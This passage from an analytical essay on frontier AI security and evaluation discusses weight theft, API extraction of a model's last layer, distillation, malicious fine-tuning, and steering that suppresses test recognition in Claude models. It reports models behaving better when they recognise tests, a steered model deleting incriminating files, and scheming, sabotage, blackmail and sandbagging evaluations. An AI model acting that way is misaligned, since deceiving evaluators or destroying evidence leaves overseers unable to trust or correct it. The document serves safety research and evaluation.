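RAND describes the level 3 attacker as about ten experienced people working for several months with up to $1 million, and the level 5 attacker as a thousand people working for years with up to $1 billion. It judged in 2024 that no company could yet reach level 5.

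Developers rarely claim a RAND level for themselves. When Anthropic activated its ASL-3 protections in May 2025, it said they should stop most attackers, including organised criminals and ordinary insiders, but it excluded sophisticated insiders and states that target the company specifically. That is roughly RAND's level 3 without the protection against sophisticated insiders. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) recommends RAND's levels to the industry for models that cross certain capability thresholds, but it doesn't show what Google itself has done.

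One of Anthropic's measures limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights, which slows theft because the weights are large. If a model's files took up a terabyte and an intruder could send out one megabyte a second (both figures are assumed), copying them would take nearly 12 days, during which staff might notice. The limit wouldn't slow an insider who copied the weights onto a portable drive, which is one reason the excluded insiders matter.

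By these descriptions, state agencies and insiders working for them are the most likely to steal weights from a well-protected company. They have the skill and money to fine-tune what they steal. A developer assessing how dangerous a theft would be should therefore assume a competent thief with plenty of computing power, a much stronger attacker than the one tested in most steering papers.

### What queries can recover

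A customer can learn something about the weights without stealing them. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, showed how to recover a model's last matrix through an API. That matrix $W$ turns the final internal vector $r$, which has $h$ numbers, into one score for each of the $V$ tokens in the vocabulary:

$$z=Wr.$$

The list of scores $z$ is very long, but it depends on only $h$ numbers, so every such list lies in the same $h$-dimensional space. An attacker collects more than $h$ lists from different prompts, places them side by side in a matrix $Z$ and computes its singular values, which measure how much of the variation lies in each independent direction. They fall almost to zero after the $h$-th, and that reveals the model's width. The same calculation gives

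$$\tilde W = WG,$$

where $G$ is an unknown invertible matrix, so the attacker has the last layer except for a change of coordinates.

Carlini, Paleka and colleagues recovered this matrix for two small OpenAI models, Ada and Babbage, for under $20, and found that the models' widths were 1,024 and 2,048. They also found the width of GPT-3.5 Turbo, and estimated that recovering its whole matrix would cost less than $2,000. The API didn't return complete lists of scores, so they reconstructed the lists by raising the chance of selected tokens and reading the probabilities, much as Hayase and colleagues did in their search for prompts. OpenAI and Google changed their APIs after hearing of the attack.

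The recovered matrix is a small part of the model. In Llama-3-8B, the matrix holds about 525 million of 8 billion parameters, or 6.5%, and the share is usually lower in larger models. An attacker who has only this matrix can't run the model or compute a gradient for the prompt, which would have to pass back through all the layers they don't have. No later work described here extends the attack to those layers.

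Distillation copies a model's capabilities without taking its weights. The copier collects the model's answers, and its reasoning where possible, and trains another model to reproduce them. American security agencies accused six Chinese companies of doing this on an industrial scale to Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). OKDiario's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* (2026) reports that OpenAI acts against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week that it links to such campaigns.

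People trying to copy a model especially want the hidden reasoning it writes before it answers. *Stolen AI Reasoning Could Help China Build Cheaper Rivals* (Townsend, 2026) describes a flaw that the security group Xint found in OpenAI's compaction process, which shortens long conversations. The flaw let researchers move reasoning from one model to another. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* reports that automated attacks recovered reasoning from an earlier prompt 54.0% of the time with GPT-6 Astra's original safeguards and 0.2% of the time with the updated safeguards on GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI ran these tests itself, using attackers it had built.

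It is less clear how much protection hiding the reasoning gives. OpenAI trained two copies of one student model on a stronger model's coding and defensive security work, one with the exact reasoning and the other with only what a user sees. The student with the exact reasoning usually did better at first. After further training, OKDiario reports, it led only when it could use the most computation tested and trailed when it had less. OpenAI still thinks that protecting reasoning may limit how much cyber skill a student picks up. However, the student trained on visible output was evidently not far behind, so someone who copies a model without seeing its hidden reasoning may still get a useful model.

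A distilled student has its own weights, so a steering vector found on the original probably won't work on it, given what Gupta and colleagues found about attacks on activations. The student's owner doesn't need one anyway. OpenAI warns that a student can learn a model's capabilities without its safeguards. An attacker doesn't have to break the original's refusals if its harmless answers already taught the student most of what the attacker needs. A developer can estimate this danger by distilling its own model and testing the student, as OpenAI did, but not by steering the original. An attacker could also use the student as a surrogate for building prompts against the original, as may have happened with Vicuna and GPT-3.5.

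### Testing what a thief would end up with

A developer that plans to publish a model's weights knows that outsiders will have them, so it can test for the consequences beforehand. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) did this for OpenAI's gpt-oss models in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, using a method called malicious fine-tuning. They first trained the model to comply with harmful requests, which they treated as the easy step. They then used reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts, to make it as capable as they could in two dangerous fields.

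For biology, they collected tasks related to creating biological threats and trained the model on them with access to a web browser. For cybersecurity, they trained it on capture-the-flag challenges, exercises in which the solver breaks into a system to retrieve a hidden string. This training goes well beyond that in most academic studies of tampering, which stop fine-tuning when the model starts answering questions it used to refuse.

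OpenAI's closed o3 did better than the maliciously fine-tuned gpt-oss in both fields, and OpenAI had already rated o3 below the "High" level of danger in its safety framework. Compared with other open-weight models, including versions of DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3, gpt-oss might add slightly to the biological capabilities already available, but it did not substantially advance the frontier. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release gpt-oss.

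The comparison with other open models is the most useful part of the design. Almost any open model will help with something harmful once somebody fine-tunes it, so nearly every release would fail a test that checked only whether tampering works. Wallace and colleagues asked how much a determined attacker would gain from this model over the ones they could already download. Their answer depends on how well they trained the model, and a team with more time or better biology data might get more out of it. Benchmark questions are also an imperfect guide to what someone could do in a laboratory, and OpenAI had an interest in the outcome.

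The same test makes sense for a model the developer intends to keep private, because the fine-tuned version is close to what a competent thief would have after a few weeks' work. The developer doesn't need to test whether the thief could also steer the original model, since fine-tuning would already have removed the refusals that steering is supposed to overcome. In Che and colleagues' experiments, fine-tuning quickly undid unlearning.

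Steering could still help measure capability in this setting. A model may do worse on a test than it could because its training led it to hold back or because the testers prompted it poorly. If steering reveals an ability that fine-tuning missed, the developer learns more about what a thief could get from the model. The developer learns little new if steering only shows again that refusals can be removed.

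### When an equal model is already public

A stolen model adds to the danger only while no equally capable model is available for download. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated in October 2025 that open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by about three months on average. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 put the gap at four to eight months. Both estimates are about a year old, and the gap changes as companies release new models. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that researchers think open-weight models are helping China close its gap with the United States. This compares countries rather than open and closed models, but it suggests that the lead of closed American models remains under pressure.

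The gpt-oss study illustrates how the average lag between open and closed models can mislead. OpenAI released gpt-oss nearly four months after o3, yet it still did worse than o3 in biology and cybersecurity, even after Wallace and colleagues tried to make it as capable as possible in those fields. An open model could match a closed one on general benchmarks but trail it for much longer in the field that worries a developer, particularly if its makers had removed dangerous material from its training data. The relevant lag is therefore the one in the specific dangerous ability, measured after both models have been fine-tuned.

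A small calculation shows how the length of the lag and the risk of theft combine. All the numbers in it are invented. Suppose a private model could, after tampering, cause $h$ = $4 billion of extra harm for each year that it circulates without an equal open rival. Suppose the rival will appear in $T$ years, and thieves have a yearly chance $q$ of getting the weights. The chance of a theft before the rival appears is about $qT$, and a theft that does happen leaves on average half that period for extra harm. The expected extra harm is then about

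$$h\cdot qT\cdot\frac{T}{2}=\frac{hqT^2}{2}.$$

Because $T$ appears squared, halving the lag cuts the expected harm to a quarter.

A tampering test is worth money only if it could change what the developer does. Assume a 10% chance that the test reveals this danger when the developer would otherwise have missed it. Assume also that a developer keeping its weights private would then tighten security, halving the chance of theft, and that one planning to publish its weights immediately would cancel the release. The test is then worth the following amounts.

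| Situation | Equal open model exists now | Arrives in three months | Arrives in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private weights, 2% yearly chance of theft | $0 | $125,000 | $2 million |
| Private weights, 20% yearly chance of theft | $0 | $1.25 million | $20 million |
| Immediate release planned | $0 | $100 million | $400 million |

With a three-month lag, the test is worth 800 times as much before a planned release as it is for private weights with a 2% chance of theft. That ordering seems right, because developers who are about to publish a model have a very strong reason to do what Wallace and colleagues did, while the case for testing a private model depends on unknown theft rates and a lead that may not last. The zeros in the left-hand column are too low, since an additional model can do harm even when an equal one exists, such as by being cheaper to run. If $h$ is far larger than $4 billion,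 as it might be for a model that could help start a pandemic, even the smallest figure in the table would justify an expensive test.

Suppose the developer has already run that fine-tuning test, and a colleague proposes also looking for steering vectors in case someone steals the model. The chance that steering reveals a new danger might be 0.1% instead of 10%. With private weights, a 2% chance of theft and a three-month lag, the extra test is worth $1,250, which would pay for perhaps a day of an engineer's time. The test would be easier to justify if steering helped predict which prompts will work, because that would matter even if nobody stole the weights.

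## Developers' reports and evaluation standards

Anthropic steers its closed models before releasing them, although steering adds little to an estimate of what a thief could do with a stolen model. Its testers want to know whether a model behaves well only because it recognises a test. Anthropic publishes the results in system cards, the long safety-test reports that accompany its models.

### Why Anthropic steered Claude Sonnet 4.5

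Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Sonnet 4.5 describes 100 invented scenarios called honeypots. In a typical one, the model works for a company, reads its emails and finds a chance to help itself by doing something wrong, such as deleting evidence of its own misconduct before a compliance scan. Sonnet 4.5 took no misaligned action in any of the scenarios, but in more than 80% of them it wrote that the situation looked like a test.

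A clean record on tests that a model recognises doesn't reveal much about how it behaves elsewhere. Suppose it takes a share $a$ of situations for tests, and misbehaves at rate $m_1$ in those and $m_0$ in the rest. Its overall rate is

$$m=a\,m_1+(1-a)\,m_0.$$

In the honeypots $a$ was above 0.8, but it should be much lower in real use, so $m_0$ matters most. Fewer than 20 of the 100 responses bear on $m_0$ directly, and seeing no misbehaviour in 20 responses is consistent, at 95% confidence, with a true rate as high as 14%. The upper limit could be higher still, because a model may recognise a test without writing that it has. Apollo Research, an outside organisation that tested Sonnet 4.5, also couldn't rule out that test recognition partly explained the model's low deception rates, according to Fortune (2025).

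Anthropic's testers tried to estimate $m_0$ by suppressing the recognition. They chose 14 vectors that seemed to represent it. Ten came from a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations into many separate directions, called features, that researchers then label. The labels included "Fantasy / fiction" and "Living in a simulation or dream". The other four came from contrasting pairs of sentences, such as one describing a simulated conversation and one describing a real one. They then steered the model away from each vector at every token.

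### Where the 8% figure comes from

Later papers attribute to Anthropic a finding that steering raised misalignment to 8%. In the system card, the highest rate for any vector was 8–9% on 100 honeypots, which are scenarios designed to tempt the model to misbehave. Most of the other vectors gave rates of 1–5% or zero. The 8% figure therefore describes the most effective of 14 interventions on these scenarios, and it isn't an estimate of how often Sonnet 4.5 misbehaves in use.

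Taking the highest of several noisy results also exaggerates the effect. If all 14 vectors had a true rate of 4% and their results were independent, the highest measured rate would usually be 7% or 8%. The testers also tuned the steering strength to make the effects as visible as possible without making the text incoherent.

As a control, the testers steered along ten randomly chosen features matched in strength to the other autoencoder features. This produced no misaligned actions and reduced the model's remarks about tests less than the other steering did, so it is unlikely that any sufficiently strong steering would have had the same effect. The control is weaker for the four sentence-pair vectors, because their strengths varied and the random features were not matched to them. Anthropic's older Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in about 11% of the honeypots with no steering.

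In one honeypot, the unsteered model refused to delete incriminating files and didn't mention a test. After the testers suppressed the vector for simulated conversations, it worked through its routine tasks and then deleted the files without comment. Anthropic offers two explanations besides lost awareness of the test. Steering may have put the model into a mode where it takes every available action, or it may have damaged the model's reasoning.

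The effect varied a lot between tests. On 50 scenarios about sabotaging research, the unsteered model always remarked on being tested and never misbehaved. Steering raised misbehaviour to a few percent (one or a few cases). On scenarios about financial crimes, the unsteered model remarked on being tested only 10% of the time, and steering produced no misbehaviour. An earlier version of Sonnet 4.5, saved during training, was more sensitive to steering on the honeypots and sometimes did worse than Sonnet 4. Anthropic concluded that test recognition explains part of the model's good behaviour, and that the model had also improved during training for other reasons.

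### Later models

Anthropic repeated the experiment on later models with somewhat different vectors and tests, so the effect sizes aren't directly comparable. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 and *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 give the fullest accounts. In the automated audits, another AI model plays a user or sets up a situation, and a grader scores the conversation.

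| Model | Controls | Automated audits under steering | Scenarios inviting sabotage, framing or blackmail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.5 | Random features | More misbehaviour with several vectors, the largest effects well above the controls | A few percent in sabotage, none in framing (blackmail not steered) |
| Opus 4.5 | Random features | Modest rise, with a weaker rise under the controls | Slight rise in blackmail only |
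| Opus 4.6 | Vectors from neutral sentence pairs | Moderate rise with one of four vectors | Near zero throughout |

The control for Opus 4.6 was a good choice because the testers built it the same way as the real vectors, from pairs such as a train arriving at a station and a train leaving it. The vector for simulated conversations had the largest effect. It made Opus 4.6 more willing to cooperate with misuse and harmful system prompts, and had smaller effects on deception and self-preservation. Even with this steering, the model misbehaved less than an unsteered Sonnet 4.5.

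For Opus 4.6, the testers also checked whether steering had removed the model's awareness of being tested or only its remarks about it. They used an activation oracle, a tool that describes a model's activations in words, on 50 randomly chosen tokens from each reply in the blackmail scenario. They counted a reply as aware if the description for any of these tokens suggested that the model was thinking about an evaluation. Steering substantially lowered the share of aware replies, but the share stayed fairly high. The near-zero misbehaviour in that scenario is therefore weak evidence about how a model behaves when it doesn't suspect a test.

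The pattern seems to have continued in 2026. hugobowne's *Evaluation Awareness* reports that, in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, steering made the model cooperate more with misuse and harmful system prompts but had limited effects on deception, power-seeking and self-preservation. In June, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5's internal representations seemed to largely distinguish evaluations from real use. The company had seen only modest effects on behaviour but considered the trend worth watching.

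These findings have had a more visible effect on which tests Anthropic trusts than on whether it releases a model. Anthropic stopped treating the sabotage, framing and blackmail scenarios as its main evidence on such risks because models recognised them as tests so often. It withheld full results from a similar set for the same reason, according to a passage from the Claude Haiku 4.5 card quoted by Willison. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* for Opus 4.6 discusses test recognition in arguing that the model could not undermine its own alignment assessment. In the Opus 4.6 card, Anthropic says that none of the misbehaviour it found was serious enough to affect deployment.

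### A test with no attacker in it

The testers steer Sonnet 4.5 to imitate an ordinary condition of deployment, in which the model has no reason to suspect a test. If it deletes evidence when it believes the situation is real, a customer can encounter the problem without special access. Sceptics object to steering results because API customers can't steer, but that objection doesn't apply here because the steering isn't meant to simulate an attack.

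The results are relevant to misuse by customers, though. If Opus 4.6 refuses harmful requests partly because they look like tests, it may refuse less often in real use than in testing. Anthropic raises this possibility and a more reassuring one, that asking whether a request is a test may be part of how the model spots misuse, in which case it would do the same with real customers. The blogger thezvi remarks in *Claude Opus 4.6* that this shouldn't be hard to test. Anthropic could measure how strongly the vector is active on real misuse attempts in its logs. If it is as active there as in the tests, the reassuring explanation becomes much more likely.

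The objection that steering creates unnatural states is harder to answer. In ordinary use, some prompt produces every state the model is in, but steering almost certainly puts it in a state that no prompt would produce. A steered model may therefore misbehave because steering has disrupted it, rather than because it no longer suspects it is being tested. The Opus 4.5 results show that this happens, since steering with random features also increased misbehaviour, and Anthropic attributes some of the effect to the model being pushed outside its normal range. On the tests of user deception and sycophancy, random vectors sometimes changed the scores as much as the chosen ones did, and some of the chosen vectors made the model behave better.

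Even a carefully controlled vector might represent more than one concept. If it combined "this is a test" with "behave ethically", removing it would produce misbehaviour unrelated to tests. Anthropic considers this unlikely because its sentence pairs do not mention good or bad conduct, but can't rule it out.

Testers can get around the problem by looking at activations without changing them. For the earlier version of Sonnet 4.5, they collected ten responses to each of the 100 honeypots. Among the responses that didn't mention a test, the activity of four of the features was slightly better than chance at predicting which were misaligned. So the features seem to play some part in the model's normal behaviour, but they explain very little of the variation between responses.

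Another check is to try the method on a model whose behaviour when unobserved is already known. In *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act Like They Are Deployed* (2025), Hua and colleagues trained a model to write a particular kind of programming annotation only when it thought it was being evaluated. Steering made it behave as it did in deployment. This check has the same weakness as password-locked models, since the researchers deliberately trained the behaviour in.

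Steering in this setting therefore isn't a worst-case proxy, because the result understates $m_0$ if some awareness survives and overstates it if the disturbance itself causes misbehaviour. A high rate is a reason to build a more realistic test, though a low rate doesn't guarantee good behaviour. Anthropic recommends making white-box audits a standard part of pre-release testing, but adds that even a perfect understanding of behaviour in contrived tests would not be enough.

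In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), OpenAI and Apollo Research avoided unnatural activations by editing the reasoning a model writes before it acts. The model took more covert actions when they removed statements that the situation was a test, and fewer when they strengthened those statements. Customers usually can't edit this reasoning either, but the edits are text, so the model stays in states that text can produce. The method can't detect awareness that never appears in the reasoning.

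Google DeepMind's *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness* (2025) tests whether a model can work out facts about its surroundings and evade oversight. A model that fails these tests probably couldn't sustain a deception, whatever its goals. That argument weakens as models improve, and developers then need to know how a capable model behaves when it doesn't suspect it is being tested.

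### What developers assume about attackers

Anthropic's most routine white-box test of a closed model measures dangerous capabilities in "helpful-only" versions, which have no harmlessness training and are trained to refuse nothing, alongside the normal ones. For Sonnet 4.5, testers took the scores of all versions into account. This assumes, in effect, an attacker who has already got past all the refusals, whether with a perfect jailbreak or with stolen weights. Based on such tests, Anthropic couldn't rule out that Sonnet 4.5 needed ASL-3 protections, so it released the model with them as a precaution.

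Results for Opus 4.6 show why the helpful-only version is useful. Anthropic searched about 200 tasks for scores that fell as training went on, which might mean that the model was hiding its ability, and found eight. Scores on three tasks about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons fell because later versions refused more often, while the helpful-only version didn't refuse and scored highly. A tester with only the public model could have mistaken those refusals for inability. Steering Opus 4.6 away from refusal and test recognition did not significantly change its accuracy on two sets of biology questions, so in this case steering added only some reassurance.

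OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) makes a similar assumption. It calls for tests that approximate what the relevant adversary could get out of the model, using a version that almost never refuses for safety reasons. For gpt-oss, OpenAI assumed a stronger adversary who could also train the model in dangerous fields, because anyone could do so after release.

All three companies treat access to the weights mainly as a security problem and handle misuse of the deployed model separately. This is why Anthropic has ASL-3 security and Google DeepMind recommends RAND's security levels. Under this approach, a closed model could be acceptable even if steering always overcame its refusals, provided that the filters work and the weights don't leak. That is close to the sceptics' position. Safety then depends heavily on the filters, since the capability tests assume that refusals will fail.

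Guidance from public bodies also links the choice of test to the assumed attacker. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), a taxonomy from the American standards agency NIST, says that white-box attacks rest on very strong assumptions and are useful mainly for testing a system against worst-case adversaries and for evaluating defences. UK AISI's *Principles for Evaluating Misuse Safeguards of Frontier AI Systems* (2025) asks developers to begin by stating which outcomes are unacceptable, which attackers are in scope and what assumptions the developers are making. A developer who follows the AISI guidance could cite a steering result as evidence about misuse only by arguing that the attackers in scope can alter activations, or that the result predicts something those attackers can do.

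The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025), which companies can sign to show that they comply with European law, separates the two purposes of testing more clearly. It asks signatories to draw out a model's capabilities as well as relevant misusers could, and to minimise the risk that the model deceives its evaluators, for instance by deliberately doing badly on tests. Anthropic's steering tests fit the second request, which doesn't depend on what a customer can do.

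### Access for outside evaluators

The EU Code also says that outside evaluators should have "appropriate" access, which may mean best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative. Charnock and colleagues point out that the Code doesn't explain what any of these standards involves. In January 2026 they proposed three access levels, which they believe correspond to the three standards.

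| Level | Access to the model | Information about it | Standard in the Code | When it might suit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box | Minimal | Best practice | Minor updates and low-risk models |
| AL2 | Grey-box | Substantial | State of the art | Significant jumps in capability |
| AL3 | White-box | Comprehensive | More innovative | Step changes in capability, or a release that depends on the results |

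The information covers training data, deployment settings, the company's own test results and its safety measures. With the most comprehensive access, an evaluator might see full internal reports and test the filters directly. The Code treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, but outside evaluators had about a week each with Claude Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5. An evaluator with white-box access and five working days may not have time to choose a layer, tune a vector and run controls, and a badly tuned attack makes a model look safer than it is.

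Companies resist deeper access because they fear leaks. Charnock and colleagues warn that evaluators could use a helpful-only model for a cyberattack, lose a fine-tuning dataset that strips out safety training, or learn enough from activations and gradients to reconstruct parts of the model. Evaluators who work for several companies could also unintentionally carry know-how between them. The proposed safeguards are mostly familiar from other industries: temporary accounts, access to only what a task requires, logs of who did what, confidentiality agreements and work on the company's premises. De facto white-box access would also keep the weights on the company's servers.

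The danger of a leaked finding depends on the kind of attack. Any customer could immediately use a leaked prompt that was found with gradients, but not a leaked steering vector. A company worried about its API should therefore guard the prompts an evaluator finds at least as carefully as the results of tampering tests, even though those tests require more intrusive access.

External investigators can get much less access than the proposal calls for. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) describes the only external investigation of the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Three researchers worked at OpenAI's offices for six days on seven questions agreed in advance. They couldn't query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact non-public information from their report.

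### How much an auditor gains from access

Goyal and colleagues also compared the value of access with that of more data or computing power. They trained small neural networks, called probes, to carry out three audit tasks, and varied how much of the model each probe could see, how many queries it could learn from and how large it was. They scored the probes on the second and third tasks by AUROC, the chance that a probe ranks a random bad case above a random good one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

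The first task was to estimate a classifier's fairness gap, or how differently it treats two groups of people. More queries cut the average error by 0.04 to 0.10 for all but the smallest probes, while more access cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03. That makes sense because the fairness gap is an average over outputs, which an auditor can see without internal access.

In the second task, a dishonest developer answered a query with the model's response to a different input, chosen to look plausible. Probes given only the prediction scored about 0.50 however much data they had, so more queries did not make up for the missing access. Access to the raw score added 0.08 on average, the last hidden layer another 0.06, the middle layer almost nothing and the first layer 0.05.

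The third task was to determine whether a reply was a lie, and it used four open-weight language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. These are the average scores.

| What the probe could see | 100 transcripts | 3,000 transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| No hidden layers | about 0.73 | 0.90 |
| One hidden layer | 0.92 | 0.98 |

Access to one hidden layer made 100 transcripts slightly more useful than 3,000 without it. Each further layer added 0.01 or less. An auditor who can negotiate for only one thing should ask for the activations near the output, at least for this task. These figures are averages, and the benefit varied between models. Full access added 0.21 on Mistral but only 0.08 on Gemma.

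Most of that advantage disappeared when the probes were tested on new kinds of lies. They were trained on lies from models instructed to deceive. With full access and all the data, they averaged 0.99 on lies of that kind and 0.67 on kinds they hadn't seen. On one new kind, in which a model changes its answer because the user has revealed a harmful intention, two of the models' probes scored below 0.50, and more access sometimes lowered the scores. Goyal and colleagues suspect that the extra detail let the probes fit the training lies too closely. A white-box lie detector could therefore get excellent results in a system card but fail on important kinds of deception that it wasn't trained on.

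The study doesn't cover tampering, because its probes read activations without changing them. It also leaves access to weights and training data for future work. In one experiment that Goyal and colleagues cite, a team with a model's weights and training data uncovered a hidden objective that a team with only API access didn't find. The deeper access seems to have been decisive, but the comparison can't separate the value of the weights from that of the training data.

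Researchers could use the same design to study jailbreaks by giving one group of testers gradients and another only an API, varying the number of queries and the computing budget, and counting the working prompts each group found. If the API group caught up after ten times as many queries, a company could offer outside evaluators a higher rate limit instead of gradients. Hong and colleagues measured a small difference between white-box and API-only attacks, which suggests that this substitution may often be possible for finding prompts. A higher rate limit would not help evaluators learn how a model behaves when it does not detect a test, because more queries only produce more responses from a model that may still detect the evaluation.
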